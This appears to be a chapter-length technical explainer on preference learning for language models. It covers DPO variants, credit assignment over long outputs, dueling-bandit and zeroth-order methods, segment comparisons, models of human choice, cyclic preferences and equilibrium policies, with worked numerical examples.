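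They then used the preference model without generating new outputs. Their method, DP3O, replaces each recorded click with a mixture of the click and p, the preference model's estimate of the probability that people would choose the first output. If the developer uses p alone, the weight on s(y₁) − s(y₂) becomes β(p − σ(βm)), with m now measured in favour of y₁. For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at m = 13.9, so a single click no longer pushes the two outputs apart without limit. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

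Fresh outputs should help more when they come with fresh human choices. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of coverage, which measures how well the sampled outputs represent the differences that matter for the best policy. Suppose an excellent style of summary makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's outputs. A stored set of 500 pairs (1,000 outputs) contains about one example, and 500 more pairs from the same policy would add about one more. If the first round of training raises the style's share to 5%, the next 500 pairs contain about 50.

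Kim and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. To reduce the error in the weights to ε, any method that uses only pairs from the starting policy needs a number of choices proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. Online DPO needs a number proportional to log(1/ε), if each batch is large enough. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and 4.6. The actual numbers also depend on constants and the starting policy's coverage, so a developer shouldn't expect a reduction that large. In experiments on language models, online DPO beat offline DPO and kept improving from round to round.

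Well-chosen stored data can also close much of the gap. Kim and colleagues design a sampler that mixes the policy's own outputs with others selected to measure every important difference. In their theory, it needs only two rounds of choices, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the starting policy's coverage. REBEL allows a similar mixture, since one output in each pair must come from the current policy but the other can come from stored data.

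The source of the pairs also affects which policy IPO would reach with unlimited data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show that sampling more good outputs makes the final policy more concentrated, under fairly general conditions. Suppose there are three kinds of summary with rewards of 2, 1 and −4, and the reference model is equally likely to write the best and the second-best. Both almost always beat the worst kind, so comparisons with it hardly separate them. If the worst kind makes up 90% of the summaries in the file, the win rates of the best and second-best differ by only 2.7 percentage points. With β = 0.1, IPO makes the best kind 1.3 times as likely as the second-best. If the worst kind makes up only 10%, the difference is 21 points and the best kind becomes eight times as likely as the second-best. DPO would reach the same policy with either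 file, given enough choices, because the Bradley-Terry rewards don't depend on which pairs people see.

Repeating the process strengthens the effect. If the developer replaces both the file and the reference model after each round, β limits how far the policy moves in one round, but not how far it moves overall. In the example, the second round would raise the ratio from 8 to about 80. Chen and colleagues prove that such loops can collapse onto a few outputs when people's preferences are consistent, and can oscillate when preferences form cycles. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and find similar behaviour in DPO. The risk is greatest when updates are large and the pairs come almost entirely from the latest policy, so a developer can reduce it by keeping some older pairs and updating the reference model more gradually.

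Using slightly old pairs can also reduce idle time. When a system alternates between generating outputs and training on them, each part has to wait for the other. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes doing both at once, so that the model trains on the last batch of outputs while it generates the next. The pairs are then a little out of date, but much closer to the current policy than pairs from a fixed file would be.

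## Choices over long outputs and multi-step tasks

A choice between two outputs applies to each output as a whole. If a person picks one of two 200-token summaries, the update ¼ (s(y_w) − s(y_l)) pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen summary and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those tokens made one summary better than the other. It gets harder as outputs grow from summaries into proofs, research reports and tasks in which an agent takes hundreds of steps.

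### Which tokens earned the choice

Suppose both summaries start with the same 50 tokens, so the terms for those tokens cancel exactly. The rejected summary then gives a wrong date but is excellent after that. The update lowers the probability of its good sentences as strongly as that of the wrong date. After the first difference, even the terms for identical words no longer cancel exactly, because the model computes each token's probability from the tokens before it, and those now differ.

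Undeserved credit averages out when training uses fresh outputs. The gradient for the next token, given the text so far, averages zero under the policy, so a token with no influence on the choice contributes nothing on average, though it still adds noise. The terms for different tokens are uncorrelated, so if they are of similar size, the squared size of the update grows in proportion to the output's length. If one token in 200 decides the choice, the developer needs about 200 times as many choices as if people had compared that token alone. With stored pairs, the errors may not average out, because every pass through the file repeats the same undeserved credit.

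Methods that score outputs with a number have the same problem. GRPO applies the same multiplier to every token in an output, so every decision in a long agent task gets identical credit, as *DRACO* (2026) points out. *DRACO* keeps GRPO's rewards but gives each step its own multiplier. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) divides the credit more finely, by estimating how much the update at each token position would raise the reward.

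For DPO, the obvious measure of a token's credit is its log-ratio, β log (π/π_ref). *Se-DPO* (2026) warns that a large log-ratio can mean either that the model has learned a preference at that position or that the reference model was unsure what to write there. Weighting tokens by the size of the ratio still beat uniform credit, and re-estimating the weights during training helped much more. *GAW-PO* (2026) scores each rejected token by the product of its gradient with the gradients of chosen outputs. DPO can make the chosen output less likely by lowering the probability of rejected tokens for which this product is large.

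All these methods estimate how to divide a verdict among the parts of an output, without any more information from the person who gave it. A developer can get better information by changing what people or programs compare. Step-DPO, which *GAW-PO* describes, finds the first wrong step in a solution to a reasoning problem, then compares a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct opening. The shared opening cancels out, so the credit falls on the part where the solution went wrong. But someone first has to find the mistake, which is easier in a calculation than in an essay.

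### Comparing two versions of the model

A different approach avoids dividing credit among tokens. The developer changes all the parameters slightly in a random direction, lets a person compare what the two versions produce, and steps towards the winner. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, developed this method for search engines, where the two versions are two formulas for ranking web pages. A search engine can mix both rankings into one list and infer from the user's clicks which formula did better. Their algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, is short:

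```
repeat:
    draw a random direction u of length 1
    compare the current version θ with θ + δ·u
    if θ + δ·u wins:   θ ← θ + γ·u
    otherwise:         leave θ unchanged
```

Let g be the gradient of the new version's win rate against the current one. For a small δ, the new version wins with probability ½ + δ (g·u), so the average step is γ times the average of

(½ + δ (g·u)) u

The ½ term averages to zero because u and −u are equally likely. With d parameters, the average of (g·u) u is g/d, so the average step is γδg/d. The algorithm therefore climbs the same win rate against a frozen copy of the current version as the update from a single choice does, without using s(y). Subtracting ½ from the result, as before, would keep the average step the same and halve the mean squared step size.

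The disadvantage is the division by d. A random direction is rarely close to the direction of the gradient. Its typical alignment, on a scale where 1 is perfect, is 1/√d, or about 0.05 with 367 parameters and 0.00003 with a billion. With a policy gradient, the developer can instead compute from s(y) exactly which changes make an output more likely, and needs the click only for the sign. Comparing versions therefore avoids the problem of assigning credit among tokens but requires assigning it among parameters, and a language model has far more parameters than an output has tokens.

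Yue and Joachims measure regret by taking the best version's chance of beating each version shown, subtracting ½, and adding up the results. They prove that regret over T comparisons grows no faster than T^(3/4) · √d, where d is the number of parameters. Under this bound, doubling the number of parameters could quadruple the number of comparisons needed to reach a given average regret per comparison. The proof assumes that quality has a single peak as the parameters vary, which can't be assumed for a neural network.

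They tested the algorithm on web search data from Microsoft, with simulated users and a ranking formula that had 367 weights. After ten million comparisons, it scored 0.596 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is a perfect order. A standard method that learned from relevance labels for individual pages scored 0.612. In a separate test on artificial functions, replacing each win or loss with the exact win probability made little difference, which suggests that most of the noise came from the random directions rather than from recording only a win or loss. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes two later variants meant to reduce that noise. One tests two opposite directions at each step, and the other tests a fixed set of directions and combines the winners.

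### From repeated choices to a reward difference

Zhang and Ying (2024) applied the idea to preference training in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. "Zeroth-order" means that the method estimates a gradient from differences in value, without differentiating. Their algorithm, ZPG, needs many more labels because it aims to increase average reward rather than the win rate.

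In each round, ZPG moves the parameters to θ + δv, where v is a random direction of length 1. It draws N pairs of outputs, one from each version, and asks M people to judge every pair. If a share p of them choose the new version's output, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of

σ⁻¹(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The average of these gaps over the N pairs estimates how much the move changed the average reward. The update is

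θ ← θ + α · (d/δ) · (average gap) · v

where the factor d/δ makes up for the division by d and for the small size of the move.

ZPG has to convert each pair's votes into a reward gap before averaging across pairs, because a win rate doesn't reflect how much an output wins by. An algorithm that only counted votes could move away from a version of the model with a higher average reward.

The conversion doesn't work with one label per pair. A single vote makes p either 1 or 0, and σ⁻¹ is then plus or minus infinity. The same thing happens whenever everyone agrees. Zhang and Ying therefore trim p so that the estimated gap can't exceed the largest possible one. If rewards range from 0 to 20, a single vote then counts as +20 or −20. That is just the original click multiplied by a constant, so the algorithm is back to climbing the win rate. The table shows how many labels it takes to recover gaps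 of 1 and 3 with this trimming:

| Labels per pair | Everyone agrees (gap 1) | Average estimate (gap 1) | Everyone agrees (gap 3) | Average estimate (gap 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% | 18.1 |
| 5 | 21% | 4.7 | 78% | 16.0 |
| 10 | 4% | 1.9 | 62% | 13.1 |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 1.02 | 9% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 1.00 | under 0.1% | 3.01 |

Collecting more pairs doesn't remove this error, because it has the same sign every time. Larger gaps take more labels to estimate, since people nearly always agree on which output is better. A tighter limit on the estimate would help with small gaps but understate large ones.

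Zhang and Ying's guarantee shows how the errors combine. After T rounds, the expected squared length of the remaining gradient, which is zero where no small change would help, is at most of the order of

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

where H is the number of steps in the task. The first term comes from the random search, the second from estimating each gap with only M labels, and the third from using only N pairs. When d doubles, keeping all three terms the same size takes twice as many rounds, about 16 times as many labels per pair and 8 times as many pairs. The total number of labels in the bound therefore grows with the eighth power of d, or 256-fold for each doubling. This is an upper limit for the worst case, and real tasks may need far fewer labels.

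The ZPG experiment used far fewer. A simulated agent walked for 20 steps on a grid of 25 squares, some of which held rewards, and its policy had 100 parameters. Each round had 1,000 pairs with 1,000 simulated judges per pair, for a total of a million labels. ZPG reached an average reward of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for ordinary DPO. In a version where the judges followed a different formula from Bradley-Terry, cutting the panel to 100 judges lowered ZPG's result only from 2.13 to 2.02, although the reward fluctuated more during training. ZPG was given the formula the judges used. A follow-up, *Sign-SZPO* (2025), covers the case where the formula is unknown.

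The grid was a hard test for DPO because 40% of the agent's moves went in the opposite direction to the one it chose, and because DPO had to stay close to a poor starting policy. DPO's derivation assumes that the best policy can give each complete outcome a probability that rises with its reward, but an agent can't control the random results of its moves. This randomness doesn't arise when a model writes text, since the token it picks is the token that appears, but it does when an agent depends on websites or other people. The update from a fresh choice handles this randomness without any perturbation. The environment's probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out of s(y), and the randomness only adds noise.

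Stored pairs can replace people in comparing two versions of a model. In *ComPO* (2025), a slightly altered policy counts as better if it makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. A computer can run this test for many random directions and combine the results into an estimate of the gradient. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes each test as a one-bit measurement of the gradient and acknowledges that such methods can slow down as the number of parameters grows. Both papers assume that only a small share of the gradient's entries matter, which reduces the number of measurements needed. The test is stricter than DPO's loss, which can improve while both outputs become less likely. But each stored choice still covers a whole output, so the method can't identify which sentence led to the choice.

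### Comparing short segments

A person can also judge parts of outputs. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) cuts long outputs into segments, compares pairs of segments, and applies a policy gradient to the result. This keeps the efficiency of s(y), and each choice covers fewer tokens. Unlike the steps in Step-DPO, the segments can start from different points.

Call the two segments a and b. The algorithm asks M judges which is better and converts their votes into an estimated difference D, as ZPG does. Without clipping, the loss for the pair is

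−D · ρ(a) · ρ′(b)

Here ρ(a) is the importance ratio of the current policy for segment a, and ρ′(b) is the ratio for segment b under the policy from the previous update, which counts as a constant. One step downhill moves the parameters along D · ρ(a) · ρ′(b) · s(a). In practice the program also uses the pair in the other order, with the sign of D reversed. Right after sampling, both ratios are 1 and the two steps add up to

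D (s(a) − s(b))

This is the familiar contrast between two outputs, weighted by the estimated difference. As training goes on, the loss clips the ratio for each token or action, as PPO does. P3O has the same structure but compares whole outputs generated from the same prompt.

Comparing segments with different starting points adds noise. An agent that begins next to its goal will usually win the comparison, even if it moves badly. If the segments are independent, this advantage cancels on average, for the same reason that an easy prompt doesn't bias a policy gradient. But two segments from the same output are not independent. If an insult in one sentence makes insults in the next more likely, the second sentence is a poor baseline for the first.

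A segment also affects what happens after it ends. Assmus and colleagues assume that judges add the reward within the segment to a guess at the later reward if the same policy continues. They prove that the gradient from segments equals the gradient for the full task, apart from a constant factor, if those guesses are exact, the segments are sampled in the right proportions and the policy hasn't changed since they were sampled.

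Real guesses are wrong by some amount, at most ν in their analysis, and this leads to a trade-off in the segment length L. If judges watch N steps in total, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability 1 − p, at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/p) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

where γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward. Short segments give more comparisons for the same viewing time, so the first term is small. But they rely more on guesses about the future. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 makes the first term about 3.2 times as large and reduces the weight on the guess from 0.96 to 0.61. A bigger budget shrinks only the first term, so it favours longer segments. Assmus and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a simulated running robot with six different budgets: the best length rose with the budget.

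The main robot tests compared SP3O with P3O, online DPO and ZPG on three simulated robots, using tasks of increasing length. On the longest tasks, SP3O beat all the other methods on every robot with at least one of its three segment lengths. On the swimming robot, SP3O improved as the task got longer, while the other methods got worse.

A program, rather than people, produced the labels in these tests, 50 for each pair. It had information that people would lack, because it based its guess about the future on the rewards the agent went on to collect. The number of labels also differed greatly for the same viewing time. On a task of 1,000 steps, P3O's 45 pairs needed 2,250 labels per update, while five-step segments covering the same footage make 9,000 pairs and need 450,000 labels. A person would have to stop and decide after each pair of short clips, so labelling them would take much more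 work than the viewing time suggests.

The language test was closer to ordinary preference training. Assmus and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. At each step, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations, while SP3O split them into sentences and paired the sentences at random. A classifier called Detoxify scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and one text beat another if its score was at least 0.05 lower. In this test, SP3O gave each pair a weight of +1 or −1 instead of converting votes into reward differences, so it needed only one verdict per pair.

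With continuations of 64 tokens, SP3O and P3O reached very similar toxicity for the same drift from the starting model, and SP3O did better than online DPO. With 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer steps than it had with 64, while P3O and online DPO slowed down. The trade-off between toxicity and drift stayed about the same for every method, so SP3O gained only speed.

Credit assignment is a plausible explanation. If a 256-token continuation loses because of one toxic sentence of 20 tokens, P3O lowers the probability of all 256, while SP3O can lower the probability of just the 20. But the two methods also weighted tokens differently. The software averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each text, so each token's share of the gradient shrank as whole continuations got longer, which didn't happen with sentences. The optimiser rescales its steps, which may have offset part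 of this effect. Toxicity is also unusually easy to judge one sentence at a time, whereas whether a step in a proof was a good idea often depends on what comes after it.

Other work has used real human choices between segments. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used only 100 to 500 human choices per robot task. This was enough because the researchers worked from stored recordings and first trained a network to predict which of two segments people would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. The policy learned to act more like the preferred segment than the other one. On tasks where a robotic hand manipulates a pen, it scored 75.7 on average, against 48.0 for the better of two methods that fitted a reward model. When An and colleagues replaced the people with a program that always chose the segment with more reward,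 one of the reward-model methods did much worse. They conclude that human and programmed labels aren't interchangeable, which is a reason for caution about the SP3O results.

### Reward so far or prospects

Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car that avoids the crash but gets scraped. If a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash −10, the first clip has a total reward of 0 so far and the second −1, but most people would still prefer the second.

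Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example against the usual assumption, called partial return, that people compare the sum of rewards within each segment. They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how much the decisions in a segment fell short of the best possible ones. Without luck, regret is

(best achievable reward from the start) − (reward in the segment + best achievable reward from the end)

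The speeding car could have avoided all damage, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10. The best possible outcome for the other car was a scrape, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game on a grid, with rewards in dollars, and collected 1,812 of their choices between pairs of short segments. The regret model predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. This means they typically gave the actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret did better than partial return, but neither model predicted people well. When Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to small sets of these choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return. With large sets, both models led to near-optimal driving.

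Partial return has a further problem in tasks that can end early. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any choice between segments of equal length, but it can reverse what the agent should do. For example, a reward of −1 per step leads the agent to reach its goal quickly. If the fitted model shifts that reward to +1, the agent avoids the goal to keep collecting reward. The constant is harmless for complete answers to one prompt because every answer receives it once, but in a multi-step task a longer route receives it more often.

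SP3O's assumption lies between these two models. Its judges consider prospects under the policy they are watching, which Assmus and colleagues think are easier for people to estimate than prospects under perfect play. Unlike regret, it also doesn't correct for the starting point. If two agents both play perfectly and one started closer to the goal, they have equal regret, but SP3O's judges favour the one that started closer.

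Regret and partial return predict the same choices between complete answers to the same prompt. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two agree when both segments start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance. Their predictions differ when people judge single sentences, or an agent's work before the task is finished.

Developers may be able to influence which standard people apply. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing people the calculated regret or partial return of each segment made their choices follow that measure closely, but a developer can do this only if the true rewards are already known. Training people to apply a measure also worked well in the same game. When they had to apply the training to a new game, their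 choices no longer followed one of the measures at all, possibly because the task had become too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question takes the least effort, but it had a significant effect for only some measures and settings.

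## Choices that conflict or run in cycles

Regret and partial return both depend on a single hidden reward, which may not exist when people disagree with each other. Even then, the update from one choice pushes, on average, towards outputs that win more than half of their comparisons with the current policy and away from the rest. But W(y), an output's win rate against the current policy, changes whenever the policy does. This hardly matters if one reward explains all the choices, because the output with the highest reward has the highest win rate against any policy. Otherwise, training can make an output more likely at first and less likely later.

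### A target that moves with the policy

Suppose a policy can produce three outputs called rock, paper and scissors. People always choose paper over rock, scissors over paper and rock over scissors. The policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If an output that meets its own copy gets half a win, the win rates are

W(rock) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45

W(paper) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

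W(scissors) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

The policy mostly produces rock, and paper beats rock, so training makes paper more likely. Once the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors reach 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, their win rates are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.60, and scissors is the better reply. As scissors becomes common, rock starts to win again.

The policy keeps circling even with smaller steps. A simple version of the update adds a small multiple of W(y) to each output's logit. (The average update from a choice has an extra factor of π(y), which changes the shape of the loop but doesn't break it.) Each log-probability then changes in proportion to W(y) − ½. The three win rates add to 1.5, so the three changes add to zero, and the product of the probabilities stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. The only resting point is the uniform policy, where the product is 0.037, so the policy never reaches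 it. With steps of a realistic size, the policy spirals outwards. Near the uniform policy, a loop with a step size of 1 takes about 22 updates and ends about 2.4 times as far from the uniform policy as it started.

A group's choices can form a cycle even when each person's choices are consistent. Suppose 40% of people rank three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% choose A over B, 75% choose B over C, and 60% choose C over A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

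It is less clear how often people's choices between a model's outputs form cycles. In their study of repeated training, Chen and colleagues constructed cycles from human scores for helpfulness and other attributes. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they picked one attribute at random and turned the two responses' scores on it into a probability of choosing one over the other. Even though the attribute could change from pair to pair, they got only 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences, compared with 4,924 in which preferences followed a single ranking and grew stronger along it.

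### Fitting one reward to conflicting choices

A reward model can't represent a cycle, because no three scores satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If every output has its own score, the pairwise loss is lowest when each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate over the pairs in the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that the fitted scores rank outputs by average win rate, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count.

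If the three pairs of summaries are equally common, B wins 55% of its comparisons, A 52.5% and C 42.5%. The fitted scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C. They predict that 52% of people choose B over A, but 65% choose A over B. A policy that maximises these scores as its reward, without a drift penalty, produces only B.

When the pairs come from the current policy, the average win rate in the data is W(y). A developer who refitted the reward model after every update would therefore get the same ranking as the direct route, and the policy could circle in the same way. Fitting the reward model only once gives the policy a fixed target, but that target depends on which pairs are in the data. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the winner depends on which of the three pairs is left out. Without comparisons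 of A and C, the scores rank A first and predict that 85% of people choose it over C, although only 40% do. Without comparisons of B and C, C comes first.

Duplicates can also change the ranking. If the file contains a paraphrase of B as a fourth summary, A has one more opponent that it usually beats, so A's average rises above B's. Language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

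Pukdee and colleagues prove that when chosen outputs come from a strong model and rejected ones are drawn independently from a weak one, the choice probabilities always fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so they can't form a cycle. A good fit on such a dataset therefore doesn't show whether people's own preferences are consistent.

Reward models used in practice share parameters between outputs, which can make them contradict a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank one output below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so a few large groups of comparisons can outweigh a pair on which every annotator agrees.

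### Equilibrium policies

Every single summary in the example loses to another one, but a mixture doesn't have to. A policy that produces A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30% wins exactly half of its comparisons with each of them:

against A: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5

against B: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.5

against C: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5

So no rival policy can beat it more than half the time. Game theorists call such a policy a Nash equilibrium, and one exists for any table of choice probabilities over a finite set of outputs. If one output beats all the others, the equilibrium produces only that output. The equilibrium's probabilities don't have to match the share of people who favour each output. 35% of people like B best, but B has the smallest probability because A beats it and A is common.

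Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium reflects a divided population better than the best output under a fitted reward. The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the population's preferences shift. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of people, a policy trained on the fitted reward produces only A. If one percentage point of people moves from the first group to the second, the policy produces only B. The same shift changes each probability in the equilibrium policy by at most two percentage points.

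One way to find an equilibrium is to average the policies over a full loop. Every log-probability ends the loop where it started, so each output's win rate must have averaged ½ along the way. Win rates are weighted sums of the policy's probabilities, so every output also has a win rate of ½ against the average policy. No output beats the average policy, so it is an equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version for their share-of-wins method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO). The average of the policies approaches an equilibrium under any learning rule whose average shortfall, compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, shrinks to zero. When one output clearly beats all others, the error falls in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, instead of the usual 1/√T.

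The researchers tested SPO on populations of three groups whose combined preferences over three options formed a cycle. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly for a range of group sizes. When they instead used a reward model that they kept updating during training, the policy usually produced a single option. In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane divided into slices like a pizza. Each end position lost to positions in the next slice, and within a slice, positions further out won. During training, the robot's end position moved in full circles.

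The circles match the theory, but they also show its practical weakness, which is that only the average over the whole run is an equilibrium. Each saved version of the policy walks to one place. To use the average, a developer would have to store many copies of a language model and pick one at random for each answer. The practical version of SPO instead returns the single policy that did best on validation data. SPO also did noticeably worse than the reward model in some environments when the researchers flipped labels at random, because it has no fitted model to average out the errors.

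A drift penalty can make the final policy converge, because it turns the outward spiral into an inward one. With β = 0.1, a uniform reference model and a step size of 1, a loop that would have ended 2.4 times as far from the centre as it started ends about a third as far. But the penalty also moves the point where the policy settles. If the reference model is the original policy of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the policy settles at 32.6% rock, 38.6% paper and 28.8% scissors, and a rival that always plays scissors beats it 53% of the time.

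Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, also moves the rival towards the reference model. They prove that after T updates the divergence from the penalised equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 800 updates with β = 1 and 80,000 with β = 0.1. In their summarisation experiment, the version with the least blending beat a policy trained on a reward model 59.8% of the time, while pure self-play beat it 48.9% of the time. They caution that the comparison with the reward-model policy isn't quite fair, because that policy was trained using a different model of human preference. The experiment also doesn't test how the methods handle cycles, because the best policy beat all thirteen others and so there was no cycle at the top.

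Training in rounds is riskier than taking small steps. Chen and colleagues analyse a developer who collects pairs, trains with IPO until it converges, and repeats. Suppose people pick the winning side of a rock-paper-scissors cycle with probability ½ + a, a share λ of the sampled outputs comes from the latest policy, and the rest comes from a uniform source. If the reference model stays fixed and uniform, the policy oscillates when

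a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

With 80% majorities and β = 0.1, the left side is 3 if all the outputs come from the latest policy, so the policy never settles. If half of them come from the fixed source, the left side is 0.75, and small deviations die out. If the developer instead replaces the reference model with the latest policy after every round, the policy oscillates for any value of β.

Theorists have also looked for ways to avoid the penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from the last two sets of win rates to anticipate the next. The final policy converges to the original equilibrium if there is one that gives every possible output some probability. This condition is unlikely to hold in practice, because a language model can write gibberish, which an equilibrium would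 never produce. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a weak penalty, standard methods can explore too little, with losses that grow exponentially in 1/β. The paper's variant explores deliberately, which removes this dependence.

Equilibrium methods work on language models. *Direct Nash Optimization*, which *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) re-examines, brought a seven-billion-parameter model to a length-adjusted win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo also labelled the training pairs and supplied example answers, so imitation may account for part of the improvement.

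### Answering first and revising second

An equilibrium policy gives different answers to the same question at random, which may be unwelcome where users expect consistency. Pásztor and colleagues instead propose a Stackelberg game, in which the players take turns. A Leader policy answers first, then a Follower policy sees that answer and tries to write one that people would choose over it. The Leader's training favours answers that people are most likely to choose over the Follower's.

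In the population above, the Follower answers A with C, B with A and C with B. The Leader's chance of winning is then 40% with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it always produces A. The table compares the methods without a drift penalty:

| Method | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs | 0% | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Reward model, A and C never compared | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
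| Reward model, B and C never compared | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Leader | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The Leader is easier to beat than the equilibrium policy, but the Follower helps users who ask for more than one answer. If the three groups are equally large, a user who keeps asking the Follower for another answer gets their favourite within two tries 67% of the time and always within three. With independent samples from the equilibrium policy, the user gets it within two tries 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time. A system that never repeated a rejected answer would do just as well as the Follower here, though repeats are harder to define for long texts.

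Pásztor and colleagues fitted a preference model to 11,826 human-annotated dialogues and trained a model with half a billion parameters. The Leader tied with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The Follower's revisions beat Nash-MD's answers 59.4% of the time and the Leader's own answers 60.5% of the time. Asking a policy to revise its answers wasn't enough to improve them. When the Nash-MD policy revised its own answers, the new versions won 49.3% of the time, and a policy trained with RLOO made its answers worse, winning only 40.3%. A preference model judged all of these comparisons, so they don't show how people would judge the answers.

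With an eight-billion-parameter model, the Leader scored 35.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rates, and the Follower scored 44.6%, up from 8.8% before training. But the Follower was less accurate at following checkable instructions, at 61.9% against the Leader's 71.7%. The longer prompt for a revision may make it easier for the model to lose track of the original request.

### When some people care more than others

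Choices can also mislead when there are only two outputs and no cycle is possible. Suppose 60 people give A four stars and B three, while 40 people give A one star and B five. If everybody chooses the output they rate higher, A wins 60% of choices, but B has the higher mean rating, 3.8 against 2.8. Training on choices therefore moves the policy towards A, while training on ratings moves it towards B, however much data is collected.

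The argument for B is that the majority barely cares. 60 people rate B one star lower than A, while 40 people rate it four stars higher. Choices don't record how strongly people prefer an output, so the votes would be the same if the majority had the strong preference.

The argument for A is that people use the scale differently, so their ratings may not be comparable. If we rescale each person's ratings so that the worse output gets 0 and the better one gets 1, A's mean is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, which matches the vote. People can also gain influence by exaggerating their ratings, which they can't do with choices. If the 60 people who chose A gave B one star instead of three, B's mean would fall to 2.6 and A would win.

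Real choices are noisy, and the noise carries some information about how strongly people prefer one output to the other. If people followed the Bradley-Terry model with stars as rewards, the 60 would choose A 73% of the time and the 40 would choose B 98% of the time. A would then win only 45% of choices, so training on choices would favour B as well. But a developer who sees only the 45% can't work out the mean ratings from it. Halpern and colleagues show that populations with different average rewards can produce identical choices unless choice probabilities rise in a straight line with the reward gap.

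They also report how much this can lower the average reward. Suppose everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, which assumes their scales are comparable, and people follow the Bradley-Terry model with the reward gap between two outputs multiplied by η. For large η, any method that sees one anonymous choice per person can get an average reward about η/2 times smaller than the best possible in the worst case. Equilibrium policies match this limit. Maximising a fitted Bradley-Terry reward can give an average reward smaller by a factor of about η or more. The loss grows with η because less noisy choices reveal less about how strongly people prefer one output.

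If half of a population chooses output A over output B, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. Asking each person to judge the pair again helps distinguish these cases, because indifferent people repeat their choice about half the time and people with strong views nearly always do. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population.

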